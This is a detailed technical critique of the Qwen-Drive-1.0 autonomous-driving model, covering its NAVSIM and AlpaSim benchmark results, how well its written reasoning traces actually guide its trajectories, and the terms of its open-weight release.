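NAVSIM scores have risen further since the Qwen release. In September, *DriveZero* (2026) reported the first end-to-end model to outscore the human driver on this test. The model's training doesn't rely on human demonstrations.

The recorded human drives in NAVSIM have perfect subscores for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, and 99.9 for comfort. Almost all of the 5.2 points they lose on PDMS come from progress, because human drivers cover less distance than the rule-based planner that NAVSIM uses as its yardstick. A model can therefore beat the human score only by getting further along the route. DriveZero's best version scores 92.5 for progress, against 87.5 for the human driver. The extra progress could be efficient in some scenes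 and hasty in others, and PDMS doesn't distinguish between the two.

### Choosing the best of six with the score itself

The Qwen team also reports a PDMS of 91.4 for the RL version and 89.3 for the SFT version. To get these numbers, it generated six plans for each scene, calculated the PDMS of each one and kept the highest.

A car on the road could not choose its plan this way, because calculating PDMS requires the exact positions of surrounding road users and their movements over the next four seconds. NAVSIM takes these from the recording, so the selection can discard a plan that would hit a cyclist who swerves two seconds later. The right score to compare with other planners is therefore 90.7, which the planner achieves with only one attempt. The team calls the selection common practice and clearly marks these results in its table.

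With enough varied candidates, this kind of selection can make almost any planner look excellent. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* tested it on 128 scenes with 64 candidates each. The average candidate scored 75.16, while choosing the best one in each scene gave 99.84.

Perfect selection from six candidate plans would add only 1.1 points to the Qwen planner's score before reinforcement learning and 0.7 after it. The RL version is 4.1 points below the human driver, so a better way of choosing among plans, which the team sees as room for improvement, would close little of that gap. The likely reason is the narrow range of plans seen in the PAI-AV results. The planner would need more varied candidates before a selection method could help much.

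### How well these tests predict driving

Distance from the recorded path is the weakest guide of the three scores. Xu and colleagues compared 19 entries on the Waymo test and found that those with lower average displacement error (ADE) tended only slightly to get higher human ratings. They also simulated a car driving the rated paths, with other road users reacting to it, and scored each path for collisions, progress and similar criteria. They report that the path with the best RFS was also the best in simulation in 82% of cases, compared with only 51% for the path with the lowest ADE. Each scene had three paths, so guessing would be right about a third of the time.

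This is good evidence that the raters judged well, but it covers less than a test of a planner would. The simulated car followed paths that people had already graded, whereas a new plan gets its grade from the nearest rated path, which may be metres away. The car also never replanned as it drove.

According to *BLUE* (2026), simulating the plan, as NAVSIM does, comes closer to real driving than measuring displacement alone, but it still doesn't model long interactions or errors that build up. Recorded drives can also hide differences between planners. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners in simulated highway work zones and found nearly equal overall closed-loop scores, although the planners balanced progress and safety differently. A replayed drive could not have shown this difference, because the recording determines how far the car gets.

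Results from DriveZero show that a planner can get better at recovering from mistakes while getting worse at driving from the recorded position. A harder part of NAVSIM's second version scores planners first from the recorded position and then from shifted ones, using artificially rendered images. When DriveZero's developers added simulated training data, the score from the recorded position fell by 1.8 points and the score from the shifted positions rose by 8.3. The Qwen planner's 90.7 measures only how well it drives from the recorded position.

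The version of DriveZero that outscores the human driver on NAVSIM averaged 46.6 out of 100 on HUGSIM, a closed-loop test, which was the best result among the models compared. Some of the drop is because HUGSIM uses scenes and cameras from other datasets, but a planner can clearly score near the top of NAVSIM's scale and still need a lot of improvement at driving.

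## Results in closed-loop simulation

In a closed-loop test, each mistake changes the situation the planner faces next. Suppose the planner replans every half second, and each plan takes the car two centimetres too far left. If the planner also corrects half of any existing offset, the car settles about four centimetres from its proper path. If the offset instead grows by 5% with every plan, because the images look less and less like the training data, the car is 2.4 metres off after 20 seconds. Engineers call this compounding error. An open-loop test would measure the same two centimetres in both cases.

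*Qwen-Drive-1.0* reports one closed-loop test, with weaker results than on recorded driving. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that closed-loop simulators can be unrealistic or require a lot of computation.

### How AlpaSim works

The Qwen team used AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, with 916 scenes rebuilt from PAI-AV drives. *Alpamayo-R1* describes the procedure. AlpaSim represents a recorded scene as a large set of soft, coloured blobs in 3D space, a technique called Gaussian splatting. It can use these blobs to render camera images from positions that the recording car never reached. The planner receives the images and produces a trajectory, a controller steers a simplified model of the car along it, and AlpaSim renders new images from the new position. This cycle repeats until the scene ends or something goes wrong.

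As in NAVSIM, only the planner's car can change its behaviour, and all other road users repeat their recorded motion.

NVIDIA defines these measures, apart from progress, which the Qwen team describes as scenario completion:

- The close encounter rate is the share of runs in which the car has a close encounter with another road user. The at-fault rate leaves out encounters from behind.
- The off-road rate is the share of runs in which the car leaves the drivable area.
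- Progress is how much of the scenario the car completes.
- The AlpaSim score is the average distance in kilometres between events, where an event is a close encounter or a departure from the road. The at-fault score ignores encounters from behind but still counts every departure.

AlpaSim's default protocol, as *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) describes it, counts any collision at the front or side of the car as "at fault", regardless of who caused it. If the car is late to clear a junction and a replayed vehicle drives into its side, the car is at fault, even though a real driver in the other vehicle might have stopped.

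NVIDIA ends a run at the first event. It also excludes events more than four metres from the recorded path, where the rendered images become unreliable. The test therefore covers recovery from small deviations but gives little evidence of what happens after a wrong turn.

### What reinforcement learning changed

The Qwen team ran all six models itself. The parameter counts exclude the table that turns words into vectors.

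| Model | Parameters | Close encounters, all | Close encounters, at fault | Off-road | Progress | Score, all events | Score, at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 9.8 billion | 19% | 6% | 17% | 67% | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 9.8 billion | 37% | 11% | 16% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| DriveWAM | 15.0 billion | 56% | 5% | 8% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| SimWAM | 6.0 billion | 35% | 22% | 19% | 62% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
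| Qwen-Drive-1.0-SFT | 5.0 billion | 38% | 12% | 24% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL | 5.0 billion | 41% | 11% | 12% | 48% | 0.16 | 0.37 |

Reinforcement learning cut the off-road rate from 24% to 12%, a difference of about 110 runs, which is far too large to be due to chance. At-fault encounters fell by only one percentage point, or about nine runs. That could easily be due to chance, so there is little sign that the planner became better at avoiding other road users.

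Close encounters of all kinds rose from 38% to 41%. This change is also small enough that it could be chance, but the fall in progress from 54% to 48% is a plausible cause. Suppose a recorded car drove at 10 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the simulated car drives 1.5 metres per second slower than the recorded one, the replayed car behind reaches it after about 13 seconds.

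Multiplying the event rate by the average distance per event gives a rough estimate of how far the car drove. The SFT version had 62 events per 100 runs (38 close encounters and 24 road departures) at 0.16 kilometres per event, or about 99 metres per run. The RL version had 53 events per 100 runs and drove about 85 metres per run. Events and distance both fell by about one-seventh, so the all-event score stayed at 0.16. At-fault events, which include road departures, fell more, from 36 to 23 per 100 runs, and this raised the at-fault score from 0.27 to 0.37.

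Slower driving is the most likely reason for the RL version's shorter average distance. If each run ended at its first event, fewer of its runs ended early, which should have increased the average distance. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues also describe the change as a shift towards safer but more conservative behaviour.

On NAVSIM, however, the same training raised progress, possibly because small reductions in speed compound only in AlpaSim. NAVSIM starts every plan at the human driver's speed. In AlpaSim, the planner's inputs include the car's own recent motion, so a plan that is slightly too slow lowers the starting speed for the next. If each half-second plan reduced the speed by 2%, the car would be a third slower after ten seconds. The team did not test this explanation.

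### The claim of "comprehensive gains"

According to the model card on Hugging Face, reinforcement learning produced "comprehensive gains" in human-preference alignment and closed-loop safety. The AlpaSim results don't show comprehensive gains in safety. The off-road rate improved greatly, but the at-fault encounter rate hardly changed and the overall encounter rate became slightly worse.

Encounters from behind rose from 26% to 30% of runs, but how much they matter is debatable. Many would not happen on a real road because the following driver would brake, so the all-event rate overstates the danger of slow driving. The at-fault rate understates the danger because it excludes encounters caused by a car braking for no reason in moving traffic.

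The model card's summary table gives only the at-fault score for AlpaSim, the measure on which reinforcement learning (RL) looks best. In that table, the RL version's 0.37 falls between Alpamayo-1.5 at 0.45 and SimWAM at 0.30, but the table omits Alpamayo-R1 at 0.58 and DriveWAM at 0.53. With those two included, the RL version is fourth of six and the SFT version is last. The technical report lists all six and openly discusses the loss of progress.

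### How a car that stands still can score well

DriveWAM's at-fault score of 0.53 is the second best in the table, but the Qwen team found that the car often stood still or moved forward only briefly. Its progress was 35%, and it had a close encounter in 56% of runs, nearly always from behind.

Driving less raises the score only if at-fault events fall by a larger percentage than distance. By the same calculation as before, DriveWAM drove about 69 metres per run, 43% less than Alpamayo-1.5's roughly 122 metres, and had 13 at-fault events per 100 runs, 52% fewer than Alpamayo-1.5's 27. A planner can get this result by driving in easy scenes and waiting in hard ones.

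SimWAM, by contrast, often accelerates and then fails to slow down enough for vehicles or obstacles ahead, according to the team. It completes 62% of the scenario on average but has at-fault encounters in 22% of runs, twice the rate of Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL. That difference is a good reason to prefer the Qwen planner, even though SimWAM has the higher all-event score.

More recent AlpaSim tests use a score that is harder to raise by waiting. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes a scene score from 0 to 1. The score depends on progress along the route, so a car that never moves gets almost nothing, and it drops to zero if the car leaves the road or has an at-fault collision. The newer protocol can also record driving in the wrong lane, defined as a heading more than 120 degrees from the lane's direction. The Qwen team's results include neither measure.

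### Possible reasons for Alpamayo's lead

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the half-second spacing between images limits their planner's performance. Alpamayo-1.5 receives closely spaced images that cover only the last 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for Qwen. If the car ahead began to brake 0.2 seconds ago, only the newest of Qwen's images can show it. Recent changes matter a great deal in AlpaSim because the planner has to produce new plans at short intervals.

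The results only partly fit this explanation. Slow reactions to braking should cause collisions at the front, but Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL and Alpamayo-1.5 have the same at-fault encounter rate of 11%. The Qwen planner also leaves the road less often than Alpamayo-1.5. It does worse on progress and on encounters from behind, which late images could explain if they make the car slow to move off when traffic ahead starts moving. The team could have tested this by training a planner on more closely spaced images, but it reports no such experiment.

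Training data may matter more, because Alpamayo-1.5 learned from far more driving and from three million written reasons. The team mentions this difference when discussing open-loop accuracy, and the difference probably affects closed-loop driving too. But the amount of data can't be the only cause, because NVIDIA reports the same 80,000 hours of driving for Alpamayo-R1, which had half as many close encounters as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same test.

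A smaller amount of well-chosen data can also have a large effect. *OpenLongTail* (2026) reports an AlpaSim test on rare events in which Alpamayo-R1 scored 0.534 and had a collision rate of 58.8%. Three versions of the model, each trained further on a different set of drives, scored between 0.716 and 0.764, with collision rates between zero and 11.1%. The percentages would fit a test of only 17 or 18 scenes, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

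The models also represent paths differently. Alpamayo-R1 predicts acceleration and curvature at 64 moments, and the path is computed from these values. This prevents the path from jumping sideways between waypoints, whereas the Qwen planner has to learn from examples to keep its positions and headings consistent. Alpamayo's approach could help it in closed-loop driving, though neither team isolated the effect.

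### Possible overlap with the training data

AlpaSim's scenes come from the same dataset as much of the Qwen planner's training data. The Qwen team does not say that it excluded the 916 simulated drives from training. It used about 900 hours of clips from the dataset, roughly half of the 1,727 hours that NVIDIA reports for the full set. If the team chose those clips without checking for overlap, roughly half of the simulated scenes could also be in the training data.

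It is also unclear whether Alpamayo's training data overlaps with these 916 scenes. *Alpamayo-R1* states that NVIDIA kept its evaluation data in separate geographic areas from its training data, but this refers to the company's internal recordings.

Overlap between training and test scenes would probably help less here than in an open-loop test, because a planner that has memorised a path still has to correct its own deviations. It could still help, since the test counts only events within four metres of the recorded path, where the images closely resemble the originals. Other developers avoid such overlap. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapts the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot, used 719 AlpaSim scenes for training and a separate 433 for its local test.

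### NVIDIA's own scores and newer models

NVIDIA's published AlpaSim scores for the Alpamayo models are higher than those the Qwen team measured. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo R1 10B* lists a score of 0.73 on 910 scenes, while the Qwen team measured 0.36 for all events and 0.58 for at-fault events. For Alpamayo 1.5 Nano, apparently a newer name for Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA reported 1.37 on 913 scenes in August 2026, while the Qwen team measured 0.23 for all events and 0.45 for at-fault events.

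The ranking also differs, with Alpamayo-1.5 ahead of Alpamayo-R1 in NVIDIA's results but clearly behind it in the Qwen team's test. *OpenLongTail* also puts Alpamayo-R1 slightly ahead, but on very few scenes. In *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), Alpamayo-1.5 had no collisions or road departures in a selected set of AlpaSim scenes, but it never carried out both of two opposite instructions for the same scene.

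Differences in simulator version, scene selection and camera settings could contribute to these gaps. The page for NVIDIA's public competition, the *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), also describes a simulator fault that produced false failures. The organisers corrected it in October and recalculated the existing results. Another fault could penalise a car in some scenes even when it followed the recorded path. It is unclear whether either fault affected the Qwen team's test.

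The table's most reliable comparison is between the SFT and RL versions, because both planners use the same inputs and VLM. The comparison with Alpamayo-1.5 is less certain, because the Qwen team's settings may have worsened that model's results. If they did, Alpamayo-1.5's real lead is larger than the table shows.

The Qwen team also didn't test NVIDIA's newest model, *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), which came out less than four weeks before the technical report. It has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving. It scored 1.50 ± 0.13, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5 Nano. The margins overlap, so there is no clear evidence that a model more than three times as large drives better in this test. Alpamayo 2 Super needed about 72 GB of memory on a data-centre processor, and NVIDIA presents it mainly as a teacher for smaller models that can run in a car.

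Choosing among several candidate paths can improve closed-loop driving without a larger model. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) tested this with eight candidates from Alpamayo-1.5 in 100 AlpaSim scenes. The car made more progress and left the road less often, but collided slightly more often. The Qwen planner would probably gain less because its candidates are so similar.

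Training in the simulator addresses compounding error more directly than rewarding single plans, as the Qwen team does. NVIDIA's AlpaGym lets a model drive in AlpaSim during reinforcement learning. A sample reward published by NVIDIA gives progress a weight of 1, any collision -10, leaving the road -5 and distance from the recorded path -0.01. The collision penalty also applies when the car is hit from behind, which discourages it from standing still in moving traffic.

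## Whether the written reasoning guides the trajectory

Before it plans a path, Qwen-Drive-1.0 can write a short reason for the manoeuvre, such as "Stop for the stop sign at the intersection." The team calls this a reasoning trace. It helps a passenger or a crash investigator only if the plan depends on it. If a car slows because the vehicle ahead is braking, but the written reason is a pedestrian on the pavement, an engineer who trusts the trace could spend months improving pedestrian detection without changing how the car brakes.

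Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if it only convinces a reader. A faithful reasoning trace must include whatever in the scene matters to the decision, and the trajectory must depend on the trace. The Qwen team tested the content of the traces directly, but tested their influence on the trajectory only by comparing scores with and without them.

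### How the team made the traces

The traces follow a format called Chain of Causation, which the team adapted from Alpamayo-R1. Each trace gives a driving decision and its causes in the scene. A rule-based program first works out the manoeuvre from the recorded future path, for example slowing down while keeping straight. Qwen3.7-Plus, another Alibaba model, then writes an explanation of the manoeuvre using the camera images, the past path and the navigation command.

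Qwen3.7-Plus therefore starts from what the driver did and has to infer why. If the car slowed near both a crosswalk and a speed bump, either could be the cause, and the recording may not show which.

Other models then check each trace by answering classification questions, and a program combines their answers. The models check that the manoeuvre matches the recorded path, classify the causal role of each thing the trace mentions, and reject traces that reveal future events. For example, a trace should fail if it attributes braking to a cyclist who appears two seconds later, because a car on the road could not have that information.

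The team doesn't report how many traces failed the audit, or whether people checked any of them. Human checks can matter a great deal. When Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to map causes in driving scenes for *CausalDriveBench*, human reviewers had to edit 46% of the 3,189 valid maps. A map of a whole scene leaves more room for error than one sentence, so a much smaller share of Qwen's traces could need editing.

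### What the trace benchmark measures

The team built PAI-AV-CoC from the validation split of NVIDIA's PAI-AV dataset to test the reasoning traces. The VLM writes a one-sentence reason for the car's next decision. Qwen3.5-Plus, the judge, extracts the key objects and the decision from that sentence, and the overall score counts only traces in which both are correct.

| Model | Key objects | Decision | Both |
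|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8.88% | 9.17% | 2.58% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 9.46% | 8.31% | 3.44% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-32B | 18.34% | 15.47% | 5.73% |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0 | 65.33% | 55.59% | 41.26% |

If the test has 349 examples, as the scores suggest, Qwen-Drive-1.0 got both the decision and the key objects right in 144. In another 50 it got the decision right but the key objects wrong, so about a quarter of its correct decisions came with a faulty explanation.

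The improvement over Qwen3.5-4B is large, but some of it probably comes from learning what kind of answer scores well on the test. Qwen3.5-4B scored 59% on the team's Chinese test of driving decisions, so its 9% here is unlikely to reflect driving judgement alone. The prompt calls for a brief reason without listing the possible manoeuvres, and a general model can easily write a true sentence about the traffic that doesn't match the reference.

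Qwen-Drive-1.0 had been trained for this task on traces from the same dataset. A Qwen model wrote those traces and another judges the answers, so a shared style could also raise its score. The team doesn't say who wrote the reference answers. If they came from the same process as the training traces, the benchmark partly measures agreement with Qwen3.7-Plus.

The format problems that Zhou, Zhao and colleagues suspect behind Alpamayo-1.5's low score may also have held back Qwen3.5-4B.

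The judging also omits details that matter for planning. In one published example, the reference answer is to stop behind the lead vehicle at the stop sign. Qwen-Drive-1.0 mentioned only the stop sign, and the team marked its answer correct, even though stopping behind another car requires a different path from stopping at the line.

PAI-AV-CoC never involves the Planning Expert, so even a perfect score would not show that the trajectory depends on the trace.

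### Planning with and without a trace

The SFT version of the planner works with or without a trace, and the team tested it both ways:

| Test | Without a trace | With a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo test drives (RFS) | 7.76 | 7.78 |
| Waymo validation drives (RFS) | 7.95 | 7.95 |
| NAVSIM (PDMS) | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| PAI-AV held-out drives, average error over 5 s | 1.24 m | 1.23 m |
| PAI-AV held-out drives, best of six over 5 s | 1.11 m | 1.11 m |

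The differences on Waymo and PAI-AV are too small to count as evidence of a benefit. The NAVSIM gain is more likely to be real, because that test has many more scenes and every subscore rose slightly except comfort, which was already perfect. The gain is about the same as turning 50 failed scenes into good ones. The team ran AlpaSim only with reasoning traces, so the effect of the traces on closed-loop driving is unknown.

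The planner may still use the text even though the average gain is small. In stage 3, it learned from audited traces that had to agree with the path it was learning to reproduce, so training encouraged it to use them. But on the road, the VLM writes the traces itself and is often wrong. If correct traces reduced the error by 20 centimetres in 56% of scenes and wrong ones added 23 centimetres in the rest, the average would improve by only one centimetre, as it did on PAI-AV.

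Zhou, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the trajectory does not always follow the text. They also say the model is unreliable at identifying which cause should govern its decision when one requires a faster response than another, such as a red light 20 metres ahead and a child who appears 5 metres ahead. At 25 km/h, stopping for the light takes gentle braking of about 1.2 m/s², but stopping for the child takes 4.8 m/s². Even when the general plan is sensible, the car's movement in the next second or two may not match the immediate cause in the trace.

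One sentence cannot specify a path, which is part of the difficulty. "Stop" fits both slower and faster braking, so the planner has to get the rate from the images. We should therefore expect the written reasoning to influence the choice of manoeuvre much more than it influences the exact waypoints.

### What a trace adds besides its words

The team also suggests that the gain may come from additional information that the trace gives the planner from inside the VLM. The Planning Expert can use the stored keys and values of every token in the trace. By the dimensions given earlier, that is 16,384 numbers per token, or about 246,000 for a 15-token sentence.

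These numbers encode much more than the words. When the VLM writes "stop", its internal vectors can also contain information about the distance to the stop line or a car at the edge of the image. The planner could use that information even if the sentence names the wrong cause. Writing more tokens also gives the VLM more computation before the planner starts. The gain on NAVSIM could therefore be real even if the sentence doesn't explain the path well.

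### Why reinforcement learning may weaken the connection

The traces cannot improve during reinforcement learning because the VLM is frozen. The rewards measure the quality of each path, but not whether the path agrees with its trace.

Suppose the road is clear, but one of the eight traces for a scene calls for a stop. A path that follows this trace loses points for lack of progress and for its distance from the recorded drive. Over many such scenes, training should teach the planner to rely less on the trace when the images contradict it. If traces are usually right, the same rewards can strengthen the planner's reliance on them.

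Learning to disregard a bad trace is good for safety. If the VLM writes that the road is clear while a pedestrian is crossing, the car should brake anyway. But disregarding traces also makes them less useful as explanations, because a passenger cannot tell which ones the planner followed. The team published no results for the RL version without traces and no measure of agreement between trace and trajectory before and after RL, so it is unknown whether the connection weakened during RL.

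Zhou, Zhao and colleagues propose training the reasoning trace and the path to agree. But a simple reward for agreement would also favour a path that follows a wrong trace. If training also updated the VLM, it could correct the trace instead.

### Interventions on other driving models

The most direct test is to change the written reasoning and nothing else. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION. They changed the decision in the model's own text, replaced it with a decision from another scene, deleted the text, or substituted meaningless tokens of the same length. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one about a clear road.

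A model's path can shift slightly when any word changes, even if the meaning stays the same. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T(s) = d_T(s) - d_{paraphrase}(s)$$

Here $d_T(s)$ is the distance between the path from the edited text and the path from the original text in scene $s$. If reversing the decision in the text moves the path by 50 centimetres and paraphrasing the text moves it by 35, the change in meaning accounts for only 15 centimetres.

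Changing the meaning of the reasoning moved the paths only a little compared with blanking the cameras, and this pattern held across different datasets and architectures. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is weakly coupled to the driving. However, blanking every camera is an extreme comparison, so a comparatively small effect could still matter on the road. The Alpamayo results are especially relevant to Qwen-Drive-1.0 because those models also write one sentence and pass it to a separate trajectory generator.

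Their paper also describes an earlier experiment by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning, images and background information given as text. Planning could remain strong without the reasoning or the images, but it got worse without the background text. This suggests that the models can plan from the background text without relying on the reasoning or images. Qwen-Drive-1.0 could also take this shortcut, since the car's past positions alone nearly reproduced the written trajectory in the earlier example.

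*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) tested whether models identify the right causes by masking objects in driving images. People changed their decisions only when the masked object mattered, but the VLMs changed theirs about equally often whether or not it did.

Chembu and colleagues distinguish objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from those that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crosswalk, and those that are only visible. They found no statistical correlation between models' answers about causes and the accuracy of their paths in altered scenes. However, only ten of the 13 models were built for driving, and with ten models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be distinguishable from chance. The predicted paths themselves are more informative. When a question changed the scene, they tended either to change too much or to stay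 almost the same.

Some evidence suggests that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning does affect its path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reports a Waymo record achieved with adjusted guidance, which could not have helped if the reasoning had no effect. However, the guidance might strengthen the influence of the extra internal information as well as that of the words' meaning.

### Following an instruction is a different skill

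Language2Drive, the October benchmark by You and colleagues, tests whether driving models follow a passenger's instructions. It runs the same scene twice and changes only the instruction, for example from turning left to going straight. Both manoeuvres are possible, and the pair counts as complete only if the car follows both instructions. A car that always turns left would succeed in half the runs but complete no pairs.

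The main tests used CARLA, a simulator with computer-generated roads. For 93.2% of the successful runs across the six main systems, the matching run with the opposite instruction did not succeed. In the reconstructed scenes where Alpamayo-1.5 completed no pair, it still succeeded in 11.7% of individual runs.

You and colleagues also tested Qwen-Drive-1.0, with these results:

| Setting | Planner | Single instructions carried out | Complete pairs |
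|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | RL | 1.8% | 0 |
| Reconstructed scenes | Not specified | 0% | 0 |
| Waymo recordings | SFT | 34.4% | 0 |
| Waymo recordings | RL | 35.1% | 0 |
| NAVSIM recordings | RL | 0% | 0 |

The Waymo result is the most informative because it doesn't depend on a simulator or a controller. It shows that Qwen-Drive-1.0 mostly planned the same drive whatever the passenger wanted. Each of the 241 pairs has one instruction to stop and one to go, or one to drive slowly and one to drive at normal speed. The SFT version satisfied exactly one instruction in about 69% of the pairs and never both. In a larger set of Waymo pairs, the reference paths for opposite instructions were almost 4 metres apart on average, but each of the four tested planners produced paths that differed by less than 40 centimetres.

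This is less damning than it looks, because the team trained the planner with navigation commands and reasons for manoeuvres, not with passengers' wishes. In the NAVSIM test, the researchers also set the separate navigation input to neutral or straight for every instruction. In the reconstructed scenes, Qwen-Drive-1.0 avoided both collisions and road departures in only 43% of runs, so poor driving explains some of the failures.

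Two runs with Alpamayo-1.5 show that following a passenger's instruction is also different from following the written reasoning. In the first, the instruction was to stay behind a slow truck. The reasoning described completing a pass, and the car overtook the truck, so the trajectory matched the reasoning but both violated the instruction. In the second, the instruction was to keep the lane. The reasoning described changing lanes, but the car stayed in its lane, so the trajectory followed the instruction and contradicted the reasoning.

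You et al. don't report whether Qwen-Drive-1.0's reasoning traces changed with the instruction. If the traces stayed the same, the VLM failed to act on the passenger's instruction. If the traces changed but the path didn't, the planner failed to follow them.

### A test for Qwen-Drive-1.0

Researchers could test whether Qwen-Drive-1.0's written reasoning guides its trajectory by replacing one reasoning trace with another and comparing the resulting trajectories. The model's normal sampler is random only at the start, so if the random starting values, images, past path and command are kept the same, any difference between the two trajectories must come from the trace. The images come before the trace in the sequence, so their stored keys and values can be reused, and only the new trace has to pass through the VLM.

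For each scene, the researchers would generate a separate path from each of the model's own trace, a paraphrase of it, a trace with the opposite decision, a trace with the same decision but a false cause, meaningless tokens of the same length, and no trace. They could then classify each path using the rules that were used to label the training manoeuvres. If changing "continue" to "stop" in the trace often produces a path in which the car stops, while paraphrasing the trace has little effect, the planner uses the meaning of the trace.

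A false cause in the trace may rightly leave the path almost unchanged, since "stop for the red light" and "stop for the pedestrian" can require nearly the same path if both are at the crossing. To check whether the stated cause is the real one, researchers would also have to remove that object from the images and see whether the trace and the path change, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models.

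A further run could test whether the NAVSIM gain comes from the words themselves or from the scene details that the VLM normally adds to their keys and values. The researchers would process the model's own sentence with blank images of the same size, then combine the sentence's keys and values with those of the real images. The planner would then receive the same words without the added details. If the gain disappeared, those details would be the likely source, although blank images are unlike anything in training and could cause problems of their own.

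Giving the planner audited traces for held-out drives would show how much it could gain from better text. If the path improved greatly, the VLM's mistakes would be the main obstacle. If the path barely changed, more accurate traces would do little to improve the driving.

The test should include scenes where both decisions are safe and scenes where only one is. A good planner would follow the swapped trace around either side of a parked van but not into a pedestrian. Running the test on the SFT and RL versions with identical traces would also show what reinforcement learning changed.

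## What the open release allows and what a car would still need

Outside researchers can run this test without Alibaba's help, because the company published the trained weights and the code to run them. Hugging Face's copy of the model card lists four sets of weights, 13.8 GB in total:

| Part | Size | Parameters, at two bytes each | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | 9.1 GB | 4.55 billion | Every mode, and question answering on its own |
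| SFT planner | 2.1 GB | 1.05 billion | Planning with or without a written reason |
| RL planner | 2.1 GB | 1.05 billion | Planning with a written reason |
| Perception head | 0.5 GB | 0.25 billion | 3D objects, occupied space and the road map |

The code repository also contains documentation and demo data. One script runs four planning scenes and six perception examples from start to finish, so a developer can try the system before downloading any driving dataset.

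### Five billion parameters in a "4B" model

The "4B" in the name refers only to the underlying general model. In its AlpaSim comparison, the team counts 5.0 billion parameters for the VLM and one planner, excluding the table that turns words into vectors. Subtracting the planner's 1.1 billion leaves 3.9 billion for the VLM without the table. The VLM's files hold about 4.55 billion, so the table has roughly 0.65 billion, enough for about 250,000 pieces of text at 2,560 numbers each.

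The table adds almost no computation when the VLM processes a prompt, because each token needs only one entry. But it still takes up memory, and a computer running Qwen-Drive-1.0 for planning has to hold about 5.6 billion parameters, or 11.2 GB.

### What other developers cannot repeat

The model card mentions inference code, which runs the trained network, but not training code or the processed training data. The *Qwen-Drive-1.0* page on Hugging Face also linked no dataset. Many developers would therefore call this an open-weight release rather than an open-source one.

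The planner would be the easier part to rebuild, because its recordings come from four public datasets and the technical report gives the loss, the noise settings and the rules for converting each path. Another lab would still have to generate and audit its own written reasons; the team used 685,000.

The VLM would be much harder to reproduce. A lab would have to repeat the rewriting and filtering with other AI models and find substitutes for the unnamed general datasets and Alibaba's own recordings. The resulting model might be similar, but nobody could tell whether a difference in its scores came from the method or the data.

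Developers can still train the published weights further. In the team's tests, a planner trained on an eighth of the PAI-AV samples was only about 0.3 metres less accurate than one trained on all of them. That eighth is about 110 hours of driving, assuming recording time is proportional to the number of samples. A carmaker could collect this much data in a few weeks with a handful of cars, although it would include few rare situations.

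### Running the planner

The sample code on the model card plans a path in five steps:

1. The developer installs the team's software package, downloads the weights and loads the VLM onto a graphics processor as 16-bit numbers.
2. The same command attaches a planner. The developer chooses between the SFT and RL versions by naming a folder.
3. The program reads a scene from a file, with the camera images in a separate archive.
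4. The VLM processes the images and the prompt, then writes its reason for the manoeuvre.
5. The planner generates six trajectories. The output is a block of 6 × 50 × 3 numbers, three for each waypoint in each path.

The sample code stops there. In a car, other software would have to pick one of the six paths and turn it into steering and braking.

Hugging Face also generates instructions for using the model with general-purpose programs such as vLLM, which many companies use to serve language models. The examples in those instructions send an image and a question and request text, so they cover question answering but not planning.

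The sample code has the RL planner write a reason, as it did during reinforcement learning. The planner may well work without one, since it learned from two million samples with no written reason before reinforcement learning, but this is untested. A developer who wants to save time by skipping the text can use the SFT planner instead, which scores lower.

### What the licence covers

Alibaba released the code, weights and demo data under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechNode. Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and sell the work, as long as they keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. It also licenses any of the contributors' patents that the work necessarily uses. The work comes without a warranty, including any promise that it is fit for a particular purpose or that it doesn't infringe anyone else's rights.

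That last exclusion matters here because Alibaba doesn't own most of the driving recordings behind the weights. Three companies supplied the main ones. Motional publishes nuScenes and nuPlan, the source of the NAVSIM and OpenScene data, and the others come from Waymo and NVIDIA. Each part of the system learned directly from a different combination:

| Part | nuScenes | nuPlan | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
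| VLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perception head | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Both planners | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Motional and Waymo originally released their datasets free for non-commercial use, and NVIDIA has its own licence for PAI-AV. A company that wants to sell a car with Qwen-Drive-1.0 would have to check whether each owner's current terms allow commercial use of the recordings, and whether those terms also apply to a network that someone else trained on the recordings.

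Training a new planner on the company's own drives would not settle the matter, because the VLM learned from all four collections. It also learned from 24 public sets of driving questions, several of which use the same recordings and may carry further conditions. Starting again from the general Qwen3.5-4B with the company's own data would be the cleanest option, but it would give up the driving skills that make the release useful.

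### How long one plan might take

The main text of *Qwen-Drive-1.0* gives no response times for either a data-centre processor or a chip that fits in a car, but we can roughly estimate them from the size of the network.

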